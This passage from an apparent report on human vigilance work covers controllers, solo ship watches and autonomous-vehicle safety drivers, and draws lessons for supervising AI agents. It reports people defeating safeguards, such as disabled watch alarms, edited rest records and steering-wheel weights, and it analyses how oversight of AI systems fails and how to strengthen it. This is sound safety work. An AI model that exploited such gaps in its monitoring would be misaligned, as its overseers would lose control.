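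High blood pressure was the most common chronic illness. About 32 percent of the men already had borderline or definite hypertension when the study began, and 36 more men developed it. These rates were higher than in comparison groups. Men whose blood pressure rose most at work were more likely to develop hypertension, although they handled no more traffic than the others. Rose and colleagues concluded that the work added to the risk for men already predisposed, not that it caused hypertension by itself.

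A method combining blood pressure at work, earlier clinic readings and psychological measures could identify 86 percent of the new cases of hypertension and 82 percent of the men who stayed free of it. It would still be a poor basis for rejecting job applicants, because among the roughly 280 men without hypertension at the start, it would have flagged about 31 who developed it and 44 who did not.

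About half of the men had at least one significant psychiatric problem during the study. Nobody had examined another occupation in the same way for so long, so there was no comparable figure. The most common problems were with controlling anger and other impulses, which affected 30 percent of the men at some point. Anxiety and depression were no more common than in the general population. More than half of the men drank heavily.

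Men who developed psychiatric problems or minor illnesses, such as colds and stomach upsets, handled no more aircraft and spent no more time at their positions than men who did not. They were more dissatisfied with their work or its management, felt that the job took a heavy personal toll and had been through more upheaval in their lives. Rose and colleagues had expected workload to matter more, and they recommended improving relations between controllers and managers.

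The finding about attitudes is stronger than the finding about workload. The men rated their group's morale before the researchers collected the illness data, and the researchers checked whether dissatisfied men were merely complaining more. Men who reported continuing stomach trouble, for example, had higher levels of a digestive enzyme precursor in their blood. But the team observed workload for only 2,626 working days, or about six days per man over three years. This gives an imprecise measure of a man's usual workload, which makes any link with illness harder to detect. All the men also did similar work, so the study could not show what would happen if their workload doubled.

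In the study by Rose and colleagues, the men who later burnt out had started with more energy and friendliness and less anxiety about work than the others. They did not handle more traffic, and their physical health did not get worse, but they became more distressed. The study used its own definition of burnout, so the results are not comparable with scores on a modern questionnaire. They still suggest that an employer should keep surveying even its most enthusiastic recruits.

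Other studies found less illness. Booze (1978), in *The morbidity experience of air traffic control personnel, 1967-1977*, examined the records of 28,086 controllers and found no more illness than in outside groups, except for psychoneurotic disorders. Newswise describes a University of Milan study that found no link between controllers' job stress and high blood pressure. This may be because the job selects people whose blood pressure reacts little to stress. Medical disqualification could also make a workforce look healthier by removing those who fall ill. The evidence on hypertension is therefore mixed. Rose's results are also a poor guide to quiet night posts, because most of the participants worked at busy facilities.

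If the number of aircraft does not predict most illnesses, automation that reduces controllers' workload may not prevent them. The panel expects tools that detect conflicts between aircraft to catch some errors by tired controllers, but warns that extensive automation could leave controllers with too little to do. That warning concerns alertness during a shift, and it is still unclear whether automation makes controllers more or less stressed over months or years. The panel recommends testing fatigue in simulator trials before new tools go into service. Employers could also repeat the trials at 4 am, since a tool that helps a rested controller at noon may make it harder for a tired one to stay awake.

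### Staffing, overtime and stress leave

Any roster depends on having enough controllers, and estimates of how many the United States needs differ. Venkatesh (2025) reports that the country had 13,774 in 2024, about 800 below the FAA's target. The controllers' union, NATCA (2025), put the shortage at about 3,800 and rejected the staffing model the National Academies had used.

Average overtime per controller rose from about 41 hours in 2013 to 167 in 2024, which is still only about three hours a week (Shepardson, 2025, *FAA air traffic overtime costs soar as hiring lags, report says*). Aerospace America cites a union figure that 41 percent of controllers work ten hours a day, six days a week. If they did so for 46 weeks a year, their overtime would bring the average for all controllers to about 377 hours, more than twice the reported 167. In the panel's records for early 2024, only 26 percent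 of controllers averaged more than 40 hours a week. The union figure may include controllers who work such weeks only some of the time.

Hiring more people may not reduce overtime by itself. The National Academies found no correlation between a facility's overtime and how well staffed it was, and suspect that this is partly due to inefficient scheduling. If a roster assigns too many people to quiet hours and too few to busy ones, a facility with more staff can still need overtime. An employer should compare the roster with each hour's workload before deciding that it is short of people.

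Stress leave is harder to interpret. In spring 2025, radar and communications failures affected the facility that handles traffic around Newark, as The Public's Radio reported in *Air traffic controllers say a push to modernize equipment won't fix deeper problems*. Some controllers then took trauma leave. Leave taken after a frightening event is little evidence of the strain of ordinary shifts, so an employer should record it separately from other sickness absence.

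The FAA met its 2025 hiring target by taking on 2,026 controllers. But the transport secretary said that controllers had retired at more than three times the usual rate during that autumn's government shutdown, when missed pay gave them another reason to leave. New recruits cannot quickly replace experienced controllers. In the 1970s, Rose and colleagues put the training time at three to five years, and today trainees at understaffed facilities sometimes fill positions instead of training, which delays their qualification.

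## Watching alone on ship bridges at night

A US air traffic controller who works alone at night usually has a colleague resting in the same building who can be called back. On a small cargo ship, the officer steering at four in the morning may be the only person awake above the engine room. Investigators have examined many failures by people watching alone on ships, and their findings can help an employer decide between one watcher and two.

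### Two officers, twelve hours each

On a bridge watch, the officer in charge tracks the ship's position, looks out for other vessels and changes course when necessary. The autopilot does most of the steering. Many small ships in European coastal trade carry only two officers who can keep watch, the master and the chief officer, who alternate six hours on and six hours off. With three officers, each can work four hours on and eight off.

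Working six hours on and six hours off only just fits the international rules on rest. The rules, as quoted in the *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Danio off Longstone* (2014) by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, set either a maximum of 72 hours' work a week or a minimum of 77 hours' rest. The six-hour pattern means 84 hours of each, so it breaks the work limit but meets the rest limit, leaving seven hours a week for cargo work and paperwork.

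A separate rule requires every ship to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means. In daylight, the master may let the officer of the watch do this alone after considering the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby hazards. After dark, a second person must keep the lookout.

The Danio ran aground in the Farne Islands, off north-east England, at 3:30 am on 16 March 2013. The chief officer was asleep on the bridge, and there was no lookout. He had not had enough rest. He had taken over at 11 pm after almost four hours' sleep, and two days earlier he had worked 17 hours in 24. An alert officer could have seen the islands' lighthouse for almost three hours. MAIB thinks he probably fell asleep within the first hour of his watch.

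The ship's safeguards were adequate only on paper. A notice on the bridge named a lookout for each night watch, but nobody ever did the job. When the working-hours spreadsheet turned a cell red for too little rest, the crew changed the hours until the warning disappeared. The owner's representative had audited the ship three weeks before the grounding and found nothing wrong. Auditors of any monitoring post should therefore compare the roster with evidence the watchers did not write themselves, such as door or login records.

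### The 2004 study

MAIB's *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004) covered accidents between 1994 and 2003. According to the Danio report, a third of the groundings involved a fatigued officer alone on the bridge at night. The news site gCaptain misreports this as a third of all incidents. Two-thirds of the vessels in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout, and a third of the accidents at night involved a sole watchkeeper.

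The evidence about groundings comes from only 23 ships that MAIB had data on. Eleven of them ran aground between midnight and 6 am, and MAIB considered fatigue a factor in nine of those 11. Eight of the nine ships had two watchkeeping officers, no lookout, the autopilot on and no working watch alarm, and the officer on watch had fallen asleep alone. Eight out of 23 is 35 percent, so the "third" probably refers to about eight ships. *Standard Safety* (2009), published by the ship insurer Standard Club, says the study looked at more than 1,600 accidents and near collisions, presumably the larger set from which MAIB chose cases to analyse.

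We also cannot tell from these eight ships which of the shared conditions mattered most. A second person or a working alarm might have woken the officer, and with a third officer aboard, he might have slept enough beforehand.

MAIB recommended that all merchant ships over 500 gross tonnage carry a master and two other watchkeeping officers, except in limited local operations. This would cut each officer's watches from 12 hours a day to eight if the master shared them equally. It would not put a second person on the bridge, since the extra officer would normally be asleep while the others worked. Britain proposed the change internationally but met considerable opposition, according to MAIB's *Annual Report 2014*. Between the study and June 2013, MAIB investigated 12 more groundings in which a fatigued watchkeeper had fallen asleep. In nine of them, the watchkeeper worked six hours on and six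 hours off.

### What accident files leave out

Investigators don't examine uneventful night watches, so their reports can't show how many watches officers keep alone. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much more dangerous solo watches are than shared ones.

A third of night accidents involved a sole watchkeeper, but the risk of watching alone depends on how often officers did it. If they were alone on 10 percent of night watches, the accident rate per watch was about 4.5 times as high as with company. If they were alone on a third, the rates were equal, and if they were alone on half, the rate was half as high as with company. The last case is hard to believe, but the accident files do not rule it out. Sole watches are also more common on small, thinly crewed ships, whose officers may be more tired for other reasons.

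MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) reports that 20 of 81 investigations since June 2009 involved a sole watchkeeper at night or in poor visibility, a disabled watch alarm, or both. Like the earlier count, this total combines different conditions, so it does not show how many officers were alone.

Accident files also miss most cases of officers falling asleep on watch, because if an officer dozes for ten minutes in open water and wakes up, there is nothing to investigate. gCaptain reports that 73 percent of officers in a closed vote organised by Swedish researchers in 2003 admitted to having fallen asleep on watch at least once. In research at Cardiff University, one in four seafarers said the same. The groups and methods differed, and having fallen asleep once in a career is weak evidence about a typical night. But accidents are clearly only a small part of the problem.

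Investigators also miss the benefits of a second person, because they don't hear about the times a lookout wakes an officer before the ship leaves its course. An employer who runs a monitoring post can avoid this gap by recording how many people were on every stint, including the uneventful ones, and by comparing how many planted tests people catch alone and in pairs.

### A week in a simulator

From 2009 to 2012, the EU-funded Project HORIZON measured sleepiness in 90 officers keeping watch on simulated voyages at Warsash in England and Chalmers University in Sweden. The researchers compared a schedule of four hours on and eight off with one of six hours on and six off. At Warsash, they linked bridge, engine and cargo simulators to run a continuous seven-day voyage ten times, with 40 seafarers in total (*Fatigue and Performance in Bridge and Engine Control Room Watchkeeping*, 2011).

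REF's *Project HORIZON*, a summary written for Britain's national research assessment, reports that 20 percent of the Warsash watchkeepers (at most eight people) fell asleep during midnight-to-6 am watches. Sleepiness, measured from brain activity, was worst towards the end of those watches, and reactions slowed both during a watch and over the week.

Officers who worked six hours on and six hours off were sleepier than those who worked four on and eight off, and interruptions to their rest made them even sleepier. After a night watch, they took an average of 50 minutes to fall asleep. In a six-hour break, this leaves just over five hours for sleep, even if the officer does not eat or wash. MAIB concluded from these results and its own investigations that the six-on six-off pattern could no longer be considered safe.

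The longer breaks did not completely stop people from falling asleep on watch. InterManager, the ship managers' trade association, quotes the project's finding that people in all four watch groups fell fully asleep, mainly at night and in the early morning. Adding a third officer should therefore reduce sleep on watch but not eliminate it, much as a longer gap before a night shift should help air traffic controllers.

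It is uncertain how well the percentages apply at sea. Officers might sleep more readily when no real ship is at risk, or less readily when researchers are recording their brain activity. The experiment also lasted only a week, so it could not reproduce months of broken sleep. Because it compared watch patterns, it does not show how much a companion helps.

### The watch alarm

The bridge navigational watch alarm system is a dead-man alarm that sounds unless someone shows at regular intervals that they are active, usually by pressing a button. The International Maritime Organization made it compulsory by amending its safety rules in June 2009, with later deadlines for existing ships.

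The dead-man alarm can detect an officer who has fallen asleep, collapsed or left, but only after a delay. If the officer has to reset it every 12 minutes, a ship at 16 knots can travel 3.2 nautical miles before it first sounds. That delay is usually harmless in the open sea, but in a fjord the alarm may come too late. The interval should depend on how quickly the thing being watched can cause harm. Some AI agents could do so within seconds, so a dead-man alarm would be useless unless it paused them.

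An alarm of this kind is much worse at detecting inattention. An officer absorbed in paperwork can press the button without looking up. MAIB found that crews saw the system as a nuisance, partly because older stand-alone versions had to be reset by hand. Newer ones can reset themselves when a sensor detects movement or the officer uses bridge equipment. Crews have less reason to disable the newer alarms, but an automatic reset is weaker evidence of attention, since an officer could trigger a movement sensor while making coffee. An employer could instead ask the watcher to enter something visible only on the monitored screen, though too many such requests would also become a nuisance.

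Disabling the alarm is easy when the key is available. On the Danio, the crew left the key in the control panel, and neither officer could remember the alarm ever being in use. MAIB also found ships whose voyage data recorders did not store whether the alarm was on, so an inspector could not find out afterwards that it had been off.

Other alarms on the bridge are a poor substitute for a watch alarm. In October 2024, the chief officer of the cargo ship Kairit fell asleep after sending a sailor on a routine safety check, according to the *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025) from Malta's marine investigators, MSIU. The watch alarm was off. The master came up at 6:50 am and found other alarms ringing, the officer still asleep and the ship 1.5 nautical miles off course, heading for the Danish coast. A dead-man alarm therefore has to alert someone outside the room.

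### NCL Salten

At 5:06 am on 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship NCL Salten ran aground at about 16 knots at Byneset, near Trondheim in Norway, and stopped seven metres from a cabin. The ship had a crew of 16, but the second officer was alone on watch on the bridge. *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (Schuler, 2025) reports that he admitted to having fallen asleep. He also said that no alarm had sounded, and a Norwegian inspection confirmed that the watch alarm was off, according to *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (The Maritime Executive, 2025).

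The captain had gone off watch at midnight and taken the alarm key with him, so nobody else could switch the alarm on. Accounts differ on why it was off. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reports that prosecutors originally charged him with switching it off, and that he had earlier admitted doing so to the Norwegian Coastal Administration. In court, he said he had forgotten to switch it on because he was preoccupied by a problem with the ship's cargo and draught, and forgot again when he handed over the watch.

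The captain pleaded guilty to breaking the ship safety law, and in August 2026 a court gave him a 30-day suspended sentence, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. His lawyer argued that at that speed the ship might have run aground even with the alarm on. This is possible if the officer had fallen asleep only minutes before, but much less likely if he had been asleep for an hour. The second officer was still denying negligence in late July 2026, according to NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026).

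The watch alarm's key caused opposite problems on the Danio and the NCL Salten. Anyone can turn the alarm off if the key is left in the panel, but the person on watch can't turn it on if the key is in the captain's cabin. An employer should have the alarm start automatically and require a key only to switch it off. Watch alarms already have a mode that can start them with the autopilot.

### Solong and Stena Immaculate

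At 9:47 am on 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong hit the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate off the Humber in eastern England at about 16 knots. The tanker was carrying over 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The collision caused an explosion and fire, and killed Mark Angelo Pernia, a sailor on the Solong. It happened in daylight, but visibility in the area varied between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles, and neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge, according to Ship Technology's report on the interim findings of the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB).

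The master, Vladimir Motin, was in charge of the watch alone. He told the court that he had seen the tanker and tried to turn, but pressed the wrong steering button. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, the judge (Baker, 2026) rejected this and found it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout from about 9 am and noticed the tanker, which radar had shown for about 37 minutes, only at or just before the impact.

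The chief engineer and the cook had spent 20 to 30 minutes of that time on the bridge with Motin. They had no lookout duty, and Motin did not keep a lookout even while they were there. An employer should not count a visitor to the control room as a second watcher.

A jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter on 2 February 2026, and three days later Baker sentenced him to six years in prison. Motin had routinely sailed without the watch alarm, but Baker did not find that using it would have prevented the collision. Motin denied having slept or left the bridge, and an awake master could have reset the watch alarm without looking ahead. But Baker was confident that sounding the general alarm before the impact would have saved Pernia.

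At 16 knots and in the reported visibility, a lookout who used only the window could first have seen the tanker between about one and 7.5 minutes before impact. A second person who also checked the radar could have warned Motin much earlier. Akhtar (2014) found that fatigue-related groundings often happen in monotonous conditions, with the officer inattentive or asleep, while fatigue-related collisions involve bad or badly timed decisions, misconceptions and poor communication between ships. A dead-man alarm should therefore do more to prevent groundings than collisions, where it is more useful to have someone who can question a decision.

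### When two people are not enough

On 28 July 2026, the cargo ship Misje Verde hit a family's leisure boat in a Swedish fjord, drowning a mother and daughter and seriously injuring the father and son. The master and a pilot were on the bridge. The boat was visible on radar for parts of the 15 minutes before the collision, but neither noticed it, according to NYHETERsto's *Kapteinen och lotsen döms efter dödsolyckan utanför Tjörn* (2026). An excavator on deck partly blocked the view ahead.

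The two men disagreed about who was the lookout. The master, who spent much of the trip on administrative work, said they both were. The pilot said he was navigating and the master was looking out. In September, a court convicted both men of causing the deaths through negligence, gave them suspended sentences and fined the pilot.

Adding a second person can make detection worse if each watcher then pays less attention. Suppose one attentive watcher misses 10 percent of events. Two such watchers working independently would together miss only 1 percent. But if each looks only half as much because the other is there, each misses 55 percent and together they miss about 30 percent. The actual drop in attention could be smaller, but an employer should not assume that a pair will miss only 1 percent.

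The second person also has to stay on the bridge. The sailor on the Kairit was away on his safety check when the officer fell asleep. *Maritime safety awareness case study*, from Australia's maritime regulator, AMSA, describes a Canadian case in which a tug's second mate fell asleep alone in the wheelhouse, and the other crew member on watch could not get there in time to prevent the grounding.

Two people are safer than one on a quiet night post where harm can follow before outside help arrives, provided that one of them is always doing nothing but watching. They can swap roles every half-hour or so to limit the vigilance decrement. This takes considerable staff time. On a ship, covering 12 hours of darkness takes two sailors six hours each, and MAIB found that some crews put routine maintenance ahead of posting a lookout at night. Operators of autonomous test vehicles have also been tempted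 to save a wage by removing the second person. An employer that cannot afford a pair should shorten the solo stints and have the system slow down or stop when the watcher does not respond.

### Strain and leaving

The evidence on watchkeepers is much stronger for sleep than for burnout or turnover. HORIZON's week-long voyages were too short to reveal burnout, and MAIB investigates accidents, so its reports don't measure turnover. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Project Horizon* page mentions mental and physical exhaustion as a possible consequence of seafarers' fatigue, but it lists poor sleep, working conditions, high demands and stress together as causes. This does not show that keeping watch alone exhausts people, or that a companion would make them stay in the job.

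Short contracts also make it harder to measure how many officers leave. The Danio's master had a three-month contract and its chief officer a four-month one, and both were on their first contract with the company. An officer who dislikes such a job can finish the contract and decline the next one without quitting. An employer who hires watchers for fixed periods should therefore record how many it asks back, how many accept, and whether those who worked alone decline more often than those who worked in pairs.

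## Waiting to take over in autonomous vehicles

A safety driver in an autonomous vehicle has a few seconds at most to take over, while a ship's officer who looks up late often still has minutes to change course. Of the six occupations, safety driving is the closest to watching an AI system, because the driver supervises software that engineers keep changing and whose errors are hard to predict.

Much of the industry's testing has depended on operators who wait to take over. By 2020, Google's sister company Waymo had tested its cars for more than 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020).

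### What safety drivers say about the job

For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies for about an hour each. Many had previously driven taxis, lorries or gig-work cars, and nine had left their jobs by the time of the interview. Their test cars could handle most city driving alone. When the cars met a situation they could not manage, some handed control back to the driver and others pulled over and waited. The driver was supposed to step in before either happened.

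The drivers said surprisingly little about boredom in their interviews. Twenty-four of them said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves. Few said that their attention dropped during long spells, and one thought it improved. This may be because they usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, in city traffic where unpredictable things happen often, and would be in the car if it crashed. But one driver, who called the work "very brain-intensive", felt very tired at the end of the day.

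The tedium the drivers described built up over months. One driver said that staring at the car every day taught them nothing, and that after a long time in the job they felt "extinguished". This resembles the reduced sense of accomplishment in burnout, though Chu and colleagues did not use a burnout questionnaire.

Several drivers were afraid. One almost hit an obstacle while testing a car that a remote engineer had said was fixed. The same driver prayed every morning to come home safely and had thought about changing jobs. Another pointed out that some situations develop too quickly for anyone to take over. Chu and colleagues suspect that the engineers were less careful because they did not have to ride in the cars.

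The drivers also had low standing in their companies. Most companies taught them how to operate the car but little about how it worked, so they picked up what they could from engineers. Some kept their theories about faults to themselves for fear of ridicule. One had repeatedly reported a fault at one junction and felt ignored when it kept happening. Another felt satisfied when a problem they had reported was fixed within days. An employer could therefore improve the job at little expense by telling watchers what happened to their reports.

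Many of the drivers had taken the job for its steady pay. One preferred it to gig driving because the company provided insurance and a housing fund. But they did not expect the job to last. One hoped the technology would improve enough to make the work easier, but not enough to eliminate it. Others feared companies would replace them with younger drivers. An employer can ease these worries by offering a route into other work, such as hardware maintenance, which interested several drivers.

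These interviews cannot establish how common any of this is. Chu and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, social platforms and professional groups, and sought women and people from different companies, so the nine leavers do not show that about a third of safety drivers quit. No one measured the drivers' attention, and their reports of unbroken concentration deserve some doubt because, at one company, a driver who admitted to distraction would be responsible for any accident it caused. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have been unwilling to admit neglecting their duties.

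### The Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 pm, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never predicted that she would cross its path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case the alarm was false, and not to brake hard if this could no longer prevent the crash. The design relied on the operator to intervene.

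The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and still prevent the crash.

The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor, and the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes. Her attention also does not seem to have faded during the trip, because the show started at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road. So shorter stints probably would not have helped.

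The NTSB attributes the driver's distraction to automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, usually because it rarely fails. She had completed the same test route in autonomous mode 73 times. Complacency is a plausible explanation, but some people also look at their phones in ordinary cars, and one driver's behaviour cannot show how much the automation contributed.

### One operator instead of two

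When the operator began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. That autumn, Uber gave both tasks to one person. It said a new tablet had made recording simpler, and that the change let it run more test cars. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

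A second operator might not have seen the pedestrian, since their main task was to work on a laptop. But having a colleague in the car would probably have kept the driver from streaming a television show for 40 minutes. The NTSB says a second operator can help detect hazards and remind the driver of their responsibilities. As on a ship's bridge, the benefit of a second person depends largely on what they have to do. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and explicitly made that person a backup monitor.

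Uber also filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

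Regular checks would have taken little staff time. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Reviewing ten minutes of video from each operator every week would have taken about 42 hours a week, or roughly one full-time job. The operator spent nearly a third of the fatal trip looking down, so ten minutes of video from a similar trip would probably have revealed the problem.

Uber changed much more than the size of the crew before it resumed testing in December 2018:

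| | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Longest stint at the wheel | 4.5 hours, with a break recommended after 2.5 | 2 hours |
| Most time at the wheel | 10 hours | 4 hours a shift |
| Check on attention | Occasional video reviews | A camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds |
| Emergency braking | Volvo's factory system off; Uber's held back | Both active |
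| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Because Uber made these changes together, we can't tell from later results how much each one helped. The braking change may matter most for a crash like this one. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and its standard braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them. In the other three, it slowed the car to under 10 mph before impact. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Still, employers should look for an automatic safeguard before relying on a watcher to react within seconds.

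### Who takes the blame

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed, as did the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient regulation of testing. The Board does not decide legal liability. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

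The Chinese drivers had reason to worry about blame even if they paid attention. The law held them responsible for the car's traffic violations. A company might compensate a driver, but it could not restore points lost from the driver's licence, and losing them might affect later driving jobs. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly, and eight said an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal. At one company, experienced drivers also took responsibility for accidents by newcomers they had trained.

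One driver explained that it was hard to escape blame, because a driver who takes over just before a crash may be held responsible for being involved in it, while one who doesn't take over has failed to do the job. Most drivers seemed to resolve this by taking over, as 21 of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be correct.

An unnecessary takeover can cause an accident, and it prevents the company from learning what the car would have done, so some companies told drivers to wait longer before intervening. Those drivers had to take more risk to produce better data but remained legally responsible. People with a legal duty to oversee AI systems could face the same problem. An employer who wants watchers to hold back should agree in writing to take responsibility for what happens while they wait.

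### Breaks, buttons and conversation

Waymo's published advice on fatigue covers prevention, monitoring and what to do when an operator becomes tired. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* reports that the company recommends frequent breaks, training in the signs of fatigue, and self-assessments before, during and after a shift. Cameras monitor operators for drowsiness. During long periods without activity, the car can also prompt the operator to press a button on the steering wheel, to check their movement and thinking.

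This is a company's account of good practice, and it does not show how much each measure reduces fatigue. Self-assessment also depends on whether drivers can safely admit to being tired. Before the Tempe crash, Uber told supervisors to let tired operators go home without disciplining them. That is a good rule, but an operator who would lose the rest of the shift's pay may still keep quiet. The button check has much the same weakness as a ship's watch alarm, because a driver can respond to it without looking at the road.

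In Waymo's early tests, volunteer drivers became distracted or tired even after the company told them to pay attention. Waymo decided that it was safer to develop cars that needed no human intervention, though it had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Conversation may work better than instructions. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a voice assistant based on a large language model with 40 people in an automated car on a closed track in Australia. Participants watched videos for about half an hour while the car drove, with occasional requests to take over. They then sat through seven uneventful three-minute laps with nothing to do. During the sixth lap, the assistant talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking, for example, what they could see around them. The other 15 had no conversation.

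Before the conversation, the two groups rated themselves about equally sleepy on a scale from 1 to 9. Afterwards, the group that had talked to the assistant was less sleepy than before and significantly less sleepy than the other group. The researchers also saw less fidgeting, although some people kept yawning.

Participants felt more alert after the conversation, but they gave the final rating within about a minute of it, so the benefit could have disappeared by the next lap. Cockram and colleagues did not analyse how well participants took over from the car. Participants also knew they were testing a conversational assistant, which may have influenced their ratings. A two-minute chat that is pleasant at first may become irritating after many shifts. Some participants thought the assistant could distract drivers, especially if it asked them to look around.

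The study also doesn't show that the assistant needs to be an AI. Cockram and colleagues describe an earlier simulator experiment by Bier and others in which a human companion and a trivia game both delayed signs of fatigue. In their own study, every participant sat beside a safety driver whom they were not allowed to talk to. The safety drivers had the real monitoring job, since they had to be ready to take control, but the study reports no sleepiness ratings for them. An employer who tries an assistant should test it for several weeks on people doing their normal work and compare it with a colleague or a radio. The test should measure how quickly people take over as well as how sleepy they feel.

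### Why a better system can be harder to watch

A more reliable car probably makes the job easier at first. One of the Chinese drivers often finished the day in a bad mood at a company whose cars braked abruptly, and felt much better after moving to one with smoother cars. But as failures become rarer, drivers have less to do, get less practice at taking over, and have more reason to trust the car. When it does fail, they may no longer be looking. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

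Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Autopilot was the established system, designed for motorways, while FSD Beta was unfinished and also worked on city streets. Both required the driver to supervise at all times.

Drivers using Autopilot relaxed as they gained experience. Some let their minds wander or fell asleep, and some hung weights on the steering wheel to defeat the check for hands on the wheel. FSD Beta made drivers more stressed and increased their mental and physical workload, because they had to be ready for it to do something dangerous at any moment.

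The difference may have other causes besides reliability. Automated driving is harder to supervise on city streets than on motorways, and the drivers had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months but FSD Beta for only eight. Nordhoff and colleagues also recruited mostly through online Tesla communities, whose members may be unusually keen on the technology.

Tesla owners can also switch the system off when it becomes stressful. A paid safety driver can take over briefly but must then let the car drive again, because the job is to test it. But a paid driver can have scheduled breaks, a colleague in the car and a supervisor who checks the video. Tesla owners' experience therefore suggests how attention changes with reliability, but it is a poor predictor of how exhausted employees will be.

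*Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) recorded people's brain activity on a test track and found more fatigue and underload when the car did the driving and the person only had to be available to take over.

Even careful drivers can come to trust a car too much, because they may never see it fail. If a car needs the driver to take over on one trip in 100, a driver who makes 73 trips, as the Tempe operator had on her route, has a 48 percent chance (0.99^73) of never seeing a failure. If it fails on one trip in 1,000, the chance is 93 percent. Even 73 trips without a failure can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a failure rate as high as one in 25. Uber's fleet had travelled the route about 50,000 times, so the company had a much better basis for judging the risk than any one operator. Employers should tell watchers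 how often the whole fleet fails and show them examples.

The number of uncaught failures is the number of failures multiplied by the share the watcher misses, so improving the system does not necessarily make it more dangerous, even if the watcher then misses a larger share. The table gives an invented example for 1,000 hours of driving.

| System | Failures | Share missed | Failures nobody catches |
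|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Five times as reliable | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Fifty times as reliable | 2 | 100% | 2 |

The second system is the most dangerous, because the watcher's attention has fallen faster than the failure rate. The third is the safest, even though the watcher has stopped looking. A watcher who starts by missing 5 percent of failures can at most miss 20 times that share, so a system whose failure rate falls by more than a factor of 20 must end up safer, provided that the remaining failures are no more serious. The risk is greatest in between, when the system is reliable enough that the watcher's attention drifts but still fails often enough that attention matters. Employers can check for this stage after each major improvement by creating failures on a closed track or, for software, in a test environment.

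Software updates can also make the system worse. The Chinese drivers said engineers gave them only a rough idea of what had changed in a new version. One new version had so many strange problems that the drivers felt unsafe and had to watch it very closely. A watcher who has learned to trust one version may be unprepared for the next. After an update, an employer should explain what changed, and should shorten stints and add a second watcher until the new failures are familiar.

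### Passenger-seat monitors and remote assistants

As companies remove safety drivers, some of the watching moves elsewhere. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat. Someone sitting there cannot drive normally, so the job is mostly to watch for hours and decide when to stop the car.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a team of remote assistants who can help a driverless car but cannot drive it. The car makes every driving decision itself. If assistants only respond to requests for help, they do not have to search for problems or prevent a crash within a second or two. Their strain probably comes more from the number of requests than from staying alert when nothing is happening.

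Having the system request help covers only the problems it detects. The car in Tempe never classified the pedestrian correctly and did not predict her path, so nothing would have triggered a request for advice until it was too late. An organisation that replaces continuous watching of an AI agent with a request button should expect to miss the errors the agent makes with high confidence, and needs another way to find them, such as checking a random sample of its work.

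The number of cars one assistant can handle depends on how often the cars request help. If each car makes one request every two hours and each request takes two minutes, an assistant who is busy 80 percent of the time can handle 24 requests an hour, enough for 48 cars. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 20 of those cars request help at once, the last one waits 38 minutes. As in a process plant, the employer has to staff for the largest burst of requests it must handle, or make sure the cars can wait safely.

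An auditor should measure turnover separately for safety drivers, passenger-seat monitors and remote assistants. If a company moves its safety drivers into remote assistance, the combined figures could look stable while people leave one of the jobs quickly. The records should also show which software version each person was watching and how many times they intervened.

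## Workload, breaks and supervision of airport X-ray screeners

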